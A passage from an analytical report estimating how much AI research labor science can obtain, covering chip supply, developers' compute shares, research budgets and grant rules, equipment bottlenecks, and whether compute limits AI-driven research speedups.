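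AI 2027 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Growth has been faster so far, with computing capacity increasing 2.6-fold in the year that Li studied. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in one quarter of 2026. That is as much as AI 2027 estimates the world produced in all of 2023.

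Its forecast of AI workers is much higher than Li and Bye's. In late 2027, the leading company would run 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 50 million at human speed. These copies would use 6% of the company's computing power, or about 1% of the world's. If all the world's chips ran AI at that rate, they would supply about 5 billion workers at human speed, 30 to 150 times Li and Bye's count of agents using leading models.

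Part of this gap comes from the units, since one agent may work several times as fast as a person. Most of the rest probably comes from AI 2027's assumptions that algorithms become much more efficient by late 2027 and that the company mostly uses specialized inference chips.

### What the counts leave out

Li and Bye's totals assume that all the new chips run agents, but companies also need chips for training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing power among research, training and inference. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments and only 5% to 10% for running its AI researchers. If 6% of the world's new chips ran research agents, the total would fall from between 33 and 170 million agents to between 2 and 10 million.

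The counts also don't measure ability. No model that Epoch AI tested met its employee standard, so a hundred million agents are not equivalent to a hundred million employees.

People also have to supervise the agents. In the earlier example of a scientist who only checks results, one person could oversee four researcher-equivalents. At that ratio, agents working the hours of 140 million full-time employees would need 35 million people to check their work full time. Automatic checking would reduce this number, but it is not available for every kind of research.

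Duplicated work reduces the value of a large fleet, and it also makes the uncertainty in these counts less important. Li and Bye's high estimate is about five times their low one, but five times as many equally capable researchers would speed up progress only 3.3-fold if λ is 0.75, and 2.2-fold if λ is 0.5. The 750-fold range in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI would still mean a 27-fold difference in the speed of progress with λ at 0.5.

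## Usage records: science's share of inference compute

The illustrative estimate of 3 million researcher-equivalents assumed that research gets 10% of inference compute. No AI company publishes the real percentage. Records of who uses AI chips, and for what, suggest that scientists outside the AI companies get much less than 10%.

### Who uses the chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. Installation takes a quarter or two, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) used 20% to 30% of these. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates for five developers:

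| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the chips that were running. Smaller language-model companies and people running open-weight models use some of the rest. Much of the rest goes to systems that do not produce text, such as those that choose posts and ads for Instagram. This group includes biology models, but Epoch AI does not estimate their share.

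OpenAI and Anthropic hold a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world total tripled in 2025. If the two companies start with 20% of the total and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the total, they will have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could not grow much faster than the world's supply of chips.

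### Training, experiments and customers

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Epoch AI's analysis, $5 billion of this went to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research computing went to experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that companies test ideas at various scales and generate synthetic data before starting the run that produces a named model.

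OpenAI's spending on compute rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the company split it about evenly between research and inference, at around $8 billion each. Inference spending quadrupled in a year, while research spending grew 1.6-fold. Part of the growth in inference spending came from its share rising from 29% to 50%, and that share can at most double.

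These figures leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Those chips may have added as much as a quarter to OpenAI's fleet, and including them would bring inference to about 60% of the total.

Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, most of it on research and training. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports spending of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. The newest breakdowns by use cover 2025, so they miss the rapid growth of coding agents in 2026.

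Inference in these breakdowns means serving customers. The agents that OpenAI's own researchers run are probably counted under research, so an estimate of AI labor based only on inference spending would omit them.

### Demand for tokens

Sevilla compared the tokens the world's chips could produce with the tokens people might want. The supply estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. Sevilla modeled how long the chips take to read a request and write an answer, then corrected this timing model using 111 measured runs.

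| Tokens read per request | Tokens written per request | Total output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | 500 million |

The same chips generate 40 times as many tokens when requests are short as when they are long. Agents typically make long requests, so a compute shortage would affect AI research labor before ordinary chats.

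The capacity to run a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year. Sevilla estimated demand from the total tokens that Google and other providers process, which have grown about tenfold a year. If both trends continue, demand will roughly triple relative to supply every year. In a separate calculation, if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as employees of Meta or Apple, together they would want 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Except at the low end of that range, this is more than the chips could supply at the longest request length.

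The tenfold figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because it counts tokens that providers served, so supply must also have grown tenfold. Sevilla suggests that smaller and more efficient models made this possible. The roughly threefold yearly saving from software, combined with the 3.4-fold growth in capacity, would be enough. The case for a shortage is therefore strongest for large models and long sessions.

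Prices and rationing suggest that such a shortage had begun by the spring of 2026. Hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions.

### How a shortage moves chips

When chips are scarce, their price rises until some buyers give up. A university laboratory with a $100,000 grant could rent chips for 50,000 hours at $2 an hour. If the price rose 30% and the grant did not grow, it could rent them for only about 38,500 hours.

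An AI company can respond differently to a price increase. Anthropic would have good reason to keep buying, because its revenue was $11.6 billion in the quarter when it spent $5.6 billion on computing. At a 30% higher price, the same computing would have cost $7.3 billion, still well below revenue, though the company also has salaries and other costs to pay.

Chips have already moved this way between AI companies. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its computing bill for 2025. Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium.

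Companies also move chips between their own products. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as Codex reached 4 million weekly developers. In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, and the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI reports that its other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A company that cuts back one use of its chips will often have another use for them, so outside scientists may gain nothing.

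Long contracts make it harder for small buyers to compete. Anthropic has committed to spending $542 to $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure. A laboratory that rents by the hour can use only the capacity such contracts leave available. Even Anthropic is not fully protected, since, as it warns in its prospectus, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first.

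Sevilla expects everyday users to switch to smaller models, while the largest models are used for work that justifies a high price, such as coding. A drug company could also pay for the largest models, but a historian would probably have to wait for small models to catch up.

### Estimating science's share

Studies of conversations give a first indication of science's share of AI use. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorted messages from consumer accounts by topic. Programming made up 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%, but the study had no category for scientific research. About 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 matched conversations with Claude to the tasks of different occupations, and 7.2% matched tasks from the life, physical and social sciences. Some of these conversations were probably students' homework.

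In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. In biology, 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models, for work such as reviewing literature, writing and coding.

Many researchers who use AI don't acknowledge it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) describes a study of 75,000 papers in which only one in 40 papers that seemed to contain AI writing disclosed it. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) gives a far higher figure than the biology acknowledgments, but the two figures cover different papers, and signs of AI help may mean only that a model polished the English.

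These percentages are not shares of compute, because computation per conversation or paper varies enormously. If 1% of sessions were coding agents, each using 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat, and the rest were typical chats, the agents would use 92% of the tokens. One developer's 100 agents ran up a $1.3 million bill in a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is as much as 65,000 people pay for $20 monthly subscriptions.

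Papers vary just as much in how many tokens they use. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem took 130 billion output tokens, while correcting the grammar of a manuscript takes a few tens of thousands, yet each would count as one paper that used AI.

Spending gives a better but still rough estimate. If the world has 10 million researchers and each pays $20 a month for AI, they spend $2.4 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $105 billion a year in the fall of 2026, based on figures in Stewart, so the researchers' share would be 2.3%. If only four in ten subscribed, it would be about 1%. If all 10 million paid an average of $35 a month, it would be 4%.

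Science's share of revenue can differ from its share of compute, since some subscribers use far more compute than they pay for and free users pay nothing. Still, science outside the AI companies could plausibly account for 1% to 4% of inference compute. This method would give 10% only if the average researcher spent almost $90 a month.

### AI companies' own research

Researchers at AI companies use far more. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. The median had been close to zero in February and rose most steeply from late July. Willison (2026) guesses that employees had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

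Spending $600 a day for 250 working days comes to $150,000 a year, nearly twice the stipend and allowance of a new NIH postdoc. If 10 million researchers spent this much on AI, the total would be $1.5 trillion a year, or 14 times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Most scientists therefore cannot work the way OpenAI's researchers do until AI becomes much cheaper or chips much more plentiful.

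Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently doubled about every month. This cannot last long. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If it had 1,000 researchers who each used $2,000 a day on average, they would use $500 million a year, or 1% of that budget. Doubling every month, they would use all of it in less than seven months. (The number of researchers and the average are invented, and inference costs OpenAI less than it charges customers.)

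AI research can therefore get much more AI labor than other fields even if the total supply of chips stays the same. If an estimate for all of science included AI companies, it would mostly reflect what those companies do.

### Public computing programs

Governments can give scientists computing time without making them outbid companies. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024, connects researchers with computing provided by public agencies and companies. The Genesis Mission, created by presidential order in November 2025, aims to combine the Department of Energy's supercomputers, data and AI models in one platform for science.

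The department's plans include Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, announced in October 2025. Epoch AI counts each Blackwell chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Solstice would provide about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of what the five leading developers used in December 2025.

Europe has less computing power than the United States, which Stewart reports has received 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022. JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips comparable to the H100. The European Union also plans several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, which companies would share with researchers.

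OpenAI's fleet grew by about 1.36 million H100-equivalents during 2025, or 3,700 a day. At that pace, OpenAI added the equivalent of JUPITER every week and of Solstice every ten weeks.

Public machines could still make a large difference to science, because science's current share of inference compute is so small. If inference used half of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, 1% of inference compute would be 60,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents. Solstice alone would be three to four times that size. But scientists also need public supercomputers to simulate physical systems and train their own models, so only part of each machine will run AI agents.

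A public machine's share of the world's computing capacity also shrinks quickly. If that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, the share of a machine of fixed size falls to a thirty-ninth of its original value in three years. A government that wanted to keep its scientists' share constant would have to expand its computing as fast as the companies do.

### What a larger share would add

Suppose science's share of inference compute rises from 1% to 4% over three years, while total capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. Setting science's compute at the start to 1 gives:

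| Year | Science's share | Science's compute | Compute if the share stayed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 29 | 12 |
| 3 | 4% | 157 | 39 |
| 4 | 4% | 535 | 134 |

Science's compute grows 5.4-fold a year while its share is rising. Once the share stops at 4%, growth falls back to 3.4-fold a year. From then on, scientists have four times as much compute as they would have had if the share had never risen, which keeps them about 14 months ahead.

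In a shortage, companies could outbid scientists for compute. If science's share fell from 1% to 0.25% over three years while total capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, science's compute would grow only 2.1-fold a year. Even giving science every chip would multiply its compute by at most 100, and total capacity growing at that rate would provide the same increase in less than four years.

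## Budget figures: what research funders can buy

Scientists pay for AI labor out of research budgets unless a company or a government gives them free access. These budgets are large but grow slowly, so the amount of AI labor scientists buy can grow quickly only if prices fall or they spend a larger share of their budgets on AI.

### The size of research budgets

The OECD (2026) estimates that the world spent about $3.8 trillion on research and development (R&D) in 2024. The OECD's members, mostly wealthy countries, spent $2.3 trillion of this, including $1 trillion in the United States and $0.6 trillion in the European Union. After inflation, members' spending grew 2.6% overall, 3.4% in the United States and 0.4% in the EU.

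China's research spending also reached $1 trillion, but that figure adjusts for the country's lower prices. At market exchange rates, China spends about half as much as the United States. The market-rate figure is a better guide to how much AI China could buy from companies that charge in dollars.

Budget growth of 2.6% a year is well below the 4.5% yearly growth in research input that sustained past progress. If researchers' pay rises faster than prices, the number of researchers a budget can employ grows even more slowly. For example, if real pay rises 1% a year, the budget can employ only about 1.6% more researchers each year.

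In the United States, companies fund about 75% of R&D and the federal government about 19%, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a report by the NSF's statistics center (NCSES). Of the estimated $993 billion spent in 2024, two-thirds went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes, and 15% went to basic research. Business spending is also growing faster than federal funding. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports that business spending rose 6.9% in 2024, to $765 billion, while federal funding that year was only 4% higher than in 2009 after inflation.

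The NIH, which funds medical research, has $47.2 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, about 1% more than the year before, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields, has $8.75 billion. Congress has not settled the 2027 budgets, and temporary funding runs out on December 11. The proposals come from COSSA's *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026) and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*:

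| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 budget | $47.2 billion | $8.75 billion |
| White House request for 2027 | More than 10% lower | $3.96 billion |
| House proposal | $47.3 billion | $7 billion |
| Senate proposal | $500 million more | $8.83 billion |

EU governments budgeted €130.2 billion for R&D in 2025, 2.4% more than in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported by Portugal Global. Eunews (2026) reports that 37.3% of this was mainly general funding for universities, while 6.7% went to health research. The EU's own program, Horizon Europe, has roughly €95 billion for 2021 to 2027.

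At US universities, pay and benefits account for roughly 40% to 45% of research spending. Overhead, which covers buildings, administration and other shared costs, accounts for about a quarter, and equipment for only a few percent. There is no settled category for AI spending, which matters when a laboratory tries to charge it to a grant.

### The purchasing rule

The amount of AI labor that a funder can buy is:

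hours of AI labor = budget × share spent on AI ÷ price per human-equivalent hour

The price here should include failed runs and the time people spend checking results. In log points, the growth rates simply add up:

growth in purchased AI labor = budget growth + growth of the share spent on AI + rate at which the price falls

Suppose a funder spends $5 billion a year on AI, about a tenth of the NIH's budget. At $10 per human-equivalent hour, this buys 500 million hours, or 250,000 researcher-years of 2,000 hours each. At $100 an hour, it buys 50 million hours, or 25,000 researcher-years. The same money would employ about 62,500 postdocs at $40 an hour. At $10 an hour, AI supplies four times as much labor as the postdocs, but at $100 it supplies less than half as much.

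Suppose the budget stays at $5 billion and the price starts at $10. The price studies found annual declines ranging from 40%, for tokens of a given quality, to 13-fold, for answering benchmark questions. In the last row of the table, $3 of the $10 pays for human checking, which does not get cheaper.

| Change in price each year | Researcher-years after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 250,000 |
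| Falls 40% | 417,000 | 694,000 |
| Falls 13-fold | 3.3 million | 42 million |
| AI part falls 13-fold, checking stays at $3 | 707,000 | 822,000 |

With a flat budget, the amount of research labor a funder can buy therefore grows very fast if the whole price falls, and doesn't grow if the price stays the same. If the price includes human checking, growth is fast at first and then nearly stops, because even with free AI the funder would still pay $3 an hour for checking and could buy at most 833,000 researcher-years. Raising the budget makes little difference by comparison. If it grew 2.6% a year and the price stayed at $10 an hour, the funder could buy 263,000 researcher-years after two years.

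The share spent on AI has much more room to grow. A $20 monthly subscription for every researcher in the world would cost $2.4 billion a year, only 0.06% of R&D spending. Doubling that share every year would add 69 log points to yearly growth, and it would take more than seven years to reach 10%.

Ten percent of world R&D spending is $380 billion, more than three times the recent yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. One funder can raise its spending on AI without affecting the price of AI, but if all funders did so at once, they would bid up the price of scarce chips, and some of the extra money would go to higher prices instead of more labor.

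### What researchers pay now

Spending on AI varies widely even within one field. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) surveyed researchers whose spending on commercial models over the previous 12 months ranged from $200 to $50,000. Some had also spent $3,000 to $40,000 on hardware to run open models. Asked how they would pay for commercial models in the future, they mentioned grants most often (36%), followed by their institutions (26%), free credits and collaboration from industry (24%) and their own money (12%).

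Research budgets don't include everything scientists spend on AI, since many young mathematicians pay for subscriptions themselves. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), 62% of the 181 respondents with AI subscriptions paid at least partly out of pocket. Departments or universities paid for 23%, advisors or research groups paid for 20%, and 12% had free access from an AI company. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

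They also leave out what companies give away. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of its leading models through 2027, starting with 10,000 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*). If this access were worth $200 a month per researcher, providing it to all 100,000 would be worth $240 million a year, a tenth of the $2.4 billion above. *After the Award* (2026), a paper on academic access to leading AI models, also cites programs from Anthropic, Google Cloud and the Connecticut AI Alliance. Laboratories that come to depend on free access will need money to replace it if it ends.

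Scientists seem to get much more value from AI than they pay for. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. At $40 an hour, that time is worth about $13,000 a year, over 50 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. These savings are self-reported, and a second subscription would not save another seven hours, but a gap this large suggests that something other than price keeps many laboratories from buying more.

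### What grants will pay for

US grants separate direct costs, which a laboratory charges to one project, from indirect costs, which the university recovers as overhead. Washington University's *Sponsored Expenditures Guidelines* (2017), revised in April 2026, require a direct cost to be tied to a specific project. A general AI subscription is hard to tie to one project, because a postdoc may use it for three projects and for teaching.

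UC ANR's *Expense Categories to Watch*, a guide from the University of California's agriculture division, normally treats software and subscriptions as indirect costs. The New School's *Additional Summary Information on Specific Costs* does the same for general computer services. But the UC guide allows a laboratory to charge a computer costing less than $5,000 to a grant if the project needs it. Scientists may therefore find it easier to use a grant to buy a computer than to pay for access to an AI model hosted elsewhere.

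Paying in advance is another problem. *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models* (Zumbach and McGuire, 2025) told researchers at the University of Iowa not to buy subscriptions or bulk tokens with grant money, because both count as prepayments. It recommended paying for tokens as the laboratory uses them, although it acknowledged that subscriptions and bulk purchases may be cheaper. Paying by use also makes it easier to show which project used the tokens. But agents' token use varies so much that a scientist cannot know the bill in advance.

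These are the rules of individual universities, and others may be more generous. The White House budget office has proposed a rule on federal grants that could lower the rates at which all universities recover indirect costs, though the Senate's bills would keep the rates negotiated in 2024. If the rates fell, universities would have less money for the shared software that scientists cannot charge to their grants.

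### Commitments to staff and plans

A grant often fixes a laboratory's budget for several years. A laboratory that won a five-year grant in 2023 wrote its plan before coding agents were widely available. It may be able to move money between categories, but not increase the total. Companies also misjudge their needs. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, reports that Uber's engineers had used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April. Uber can add money during the year if it thinks the work is worth it, but a university laboratory usually has to apply for another grant.

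Most of a laboratory's money also goes to people with contracts or degrees to finish. Suppose staff take 45% of the budget and each position lasts five years. About a fifth of the positions then open up each year, freeing 9% of the budget. Spending a tenth of that on AI would raise AI's share of the budget to 0.9%, about 14 times the 0.06% estimated above. Staff commitments therefore rule out a sudden switch to AI, but they leave room for years of rapid growth from today's low level.

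Replacing people also leaves fewer of them to supervise agents. If each scientist can supervise four researcher-equivalents, as in the earlier example, a laboratory that leaves a position empty can use four fewer. PhD students are also the future supervisors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that budget decisions made for other reasons are already determining who gets to do research and what a training grant pays for.

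### Laboratories and companies that own chips

In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Shared public computers ease this shortage, but unevenly. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems.

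Some companies spend more on computing than on people. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that his team spends far more on computing than on employees. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has proposed giving engineers AI tokens worth about half their base salary. Half the stipend of a new NIH postdoc would be about $32,000 a year, while a basic AI subscription costs $240 a year. At $10 per human-equivalent hour, $32,000 buys 1.6 researcher-years of AI labor and $240 buys three days.

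Two equally able scientists with different budgets will therefore produce different amounts of work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* predicts that falling prices will weaken this effect but not remove it, because the larger budget will still buy more at any given moment.

### Would budgets rise if AI research proved productive?

Suppose AI halves the cost of a given amount of research. If funders respond by buying 2.8 times as much, their spending rises 40%. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, their spending falls 30%. Whether spending rises or falls depends on how much more research they want at the lower price.

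Companies have the clearest reason to want more research. When research gets cheaper, projects that would have lost money can become profitable, and a company that cuts back may fall behind its competitors. Since companies fund about three-quarters of US R&D, total US R&D spending could rise even if the government did nothing. Successful AI research would also give scientists a stronger case for public funding, particularly to test new ideas. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists who use AI have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

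There are also good reasons to doubt that public budgets would rise. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) describes twenty years in which the NSF's responsibilities grew while its funding stayed flat. Government R&D budgets across the OECD fell 4.1% after inflation in 2024. The White House's 2027 request would cut the NSF's budget by 55% and concentrate the remaining money on AI and a few other priorities, so enthusiasm for AI does not necessarily lead to a larger budget.

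Governments could also treat AI as a way to save money. *Academic Vibe Coding* (2025) recommends AI-assisted programming partly because it lets laboratories with shrinking resources do more with fewer staff, and a legislature could use the same argument to justify cutting laboratory funding.

Past spending cannot settle the question, because research budgets grew during decades when idea productivity was falling. The evidence for an increase is stronger for business spending than for public spending, and an increase led by business would favor research with commercial uses over basic science. Even a large increase would add little to the growth of AI labor compared with falling prices. Doubling a budget over ten years adds 7 log points a year, while a 40% yearly fall in price adds 51.

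## Laboratory evidence: equipment and experiments

Even when AI labor is cheap, most sciences also need instruments, materials and time. If a laboratory has one electron microscope, ten times as many researchers will have more ideas for using it, but the microscope will still take one image at a time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research input into cognitive labor, C, and physical inputs, P:

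research input = C^γ × P^(1−γ)

Labor accounts for around 70% of US R&D spending, so γ (gamma) is set to 0.7. Ten times as much cognitive labor then raises research input only fivefold if physical inputs stay the same. If cognitive labor grew 2.5-fold a year and physical inputs grew 4.5% a year, research input would grow fast enough to sustain about 15 times the past rate of progress, compared with about 20 times if labor were the only input.

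These results depend on γ. Pay is only 40% to 45% of research spending at US universities, though overhead also includes some staff pay. With γ at 0.45, the multiple falls from 15 to about 10. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means enough labor can always make up for scarce equipment. If the elasticity were 0.5 and equipment had a weight of 0.3, even unlimited labor could raise research input only 3.3-fold.

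When equipment is scarce, extra ideas help mainly by letting the laboratory choose better experiments. Suppose the quality of proposed experiments follows a normal distribution and the laboratory can run only one. The best of 10 proposals is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 is 2.5 better, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 better. Each tenfold increase in ideas adds less than the one before, even if the laboratory can always recognize the best proposal.

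### Equipment, queues and trials

Mathematicians need little more than a computer, so γ is close to 1 in their field. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Particle physicists and astronomers share a few very expensive machines, and committees decide who gets to use them. A telescope can observe for at most 8,760 hours a year. AI can help astronomers learn more from each observation, but more observing time requires another telescope.

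US universities spent $3.6 billion on research equipment in fiscal year 2024, according to NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures*. That is 3.1% of their $117.6 billion in total R&D spending, reported in NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by FY 2023 total, source of funds*. The equipment share was 4.1% in computer science and 3.2% in the earth sciences.

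We know of no data on equipment spending per scientist, but we can estimate it from these figures. If pay is 40% to 45% of the total, universities spend 7 or 8 cents on equipment for each dollar of pay, or about $6,000 a year for a researcher who costs $80,000. Spending differs widely between fields, and this average leaves out machines owned by national laboratories or international organizations, which own much of the equipment for particle physics.

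Universities spent $2.7 billion on equipment in 2022, and that spending has since grown about 15% a year before adjusting for inflation, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment, by R&D field, source of funds*. It is growing faster than most research budgets but far slower than AI computing power.

Waiting on shared equipment can take up most of a project. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that spent about ten weeks designing and testing image-recognition models. About 90% of that time went to queuing for chips or training the models, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved only about one week. We have no comparable figures for telescopes or particle accelerators.

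Medicine has some of the longest waits. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the malaria vaccine spent 23 years in clinical trials. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, who argues that trials go much faster when a treatment works very well, as with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. The article suggests that such speed is not typical, citing semaglutide, a very effective drug that has come into wide use only recently, although its developers first filed patents in 2008.

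Suppose a drug takes four years to find and eight to test. Instant discovery would shorten the process from 12 years to 8. Companies could test more drugs at once, but each would still take eight years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a fixed lag like this would delay faster progress without preventing it. That is right if the trial is the last step, but if researchers need the result of one trial to design the next drug, they have to wait eight years in every round.

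### Compute and researchers in AI companies

The main instruments in AI research are chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for the compute they use in experiments. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

Their method looks at what companies did when compute became cheaper relative to wages:

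log(research compute per employee) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution (σ) is high if companies responded by using much more compute per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labor are good substitutes. AI researchers could then keep speeding up progress even if the number of chips stayed the same.

But larger models need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu also measured research compute by the number of experiments it could support at the size of the company's biggest training runs. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

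The same history can support both answers. As a simplified example, suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages, while research compute per employee and the size of the largest training run both grow sixfold.

| | Counting raw compute | Counting frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Halves | Triples |
| Amount used per employee | Rises 6-fold | Stays the same |
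| Implied elasticity | 2.58 | 0 |

Companies bought much more raw compute as it became cheaper. If the same purchases are counted in experiments, the price tripled and companies still bought just as many, which suggests that they could not do without them.

Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labor complements. The estimate based on experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, but Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending also suggests that experiments and unreleased models used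 more compute than the final training runs.

The data also end before AI did much research. They show how companies combined chips with a growing human staff, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if research labor grew a thousandfold.

### Do experiments limit AI research?

Inference Magazine argued in early 2025 that AI companies are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. Its main evidence is an estimate by Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, that ten times as much compute might make the Gemini program about five times as fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast AI companies should go, assumes a weaker effect, in which quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. At that rate, ten times the compute would make research 3.2 times as fast, though neither this figure nor Douglas's was measured.

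Inference Magazine also argues that a company with idle chips would hire more people to use them, because chips for experiments cost billions of dollars, far more than researchers' salaries.

AI systems that do research make this problem worse because they also run on chips. Inference Magazine guesses that a company uses about 60% of its compute to serve customers, 20% for its largest training run and 10% for experiments. Every chip that runs a copy of an AI researcher could run an experiment instead. Inference Magazine concludes that if the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the company should run no copies.

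That conclusion depends on how much compute the copies need. At the rate Douglas suggests, if the copies took half of the chips used for experiments, research would slow to 62% of its former speed, and the remaining experiments would have to be 62% more productive to compensate. If the copies took 1% of the chips, an improvement of less than 1% would be enough. The agent in the ten-week project was closer to the second case. It used about $6,000 of chip time (2,400 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour) and tens of dollars of tokens (tens of millions at the $1 per million in SemiAnalysis's records).

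Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, accept that compute could limit AI research but expect the limit to be much looser. Their 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, starts from the constant-elasticity model. In US manufacturing, the elasticity between labor and capital is about 0.7. If AI research had the same elasticity, and compute and labor had equal weights, unlimited AI labor could speed up progress by a factor of at most about six. Across the range of economic estimates, this maximum varies from 2 to 100.

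Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible and gives several reasons why AI research should be more flexible than a factory. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers can also become smarter and faster, while studies of manufacturing measure only the effect of adding workers. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for agents, need few large experiments.

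The maximum speedup also depends on the weights. If compute is already the scarcer input, as Inference Magazine argues, its weight should be higher. With a compute weight of 0.7 and the manufacturing elasticity, unlimited labor would speed up progress only 2.4-fold.

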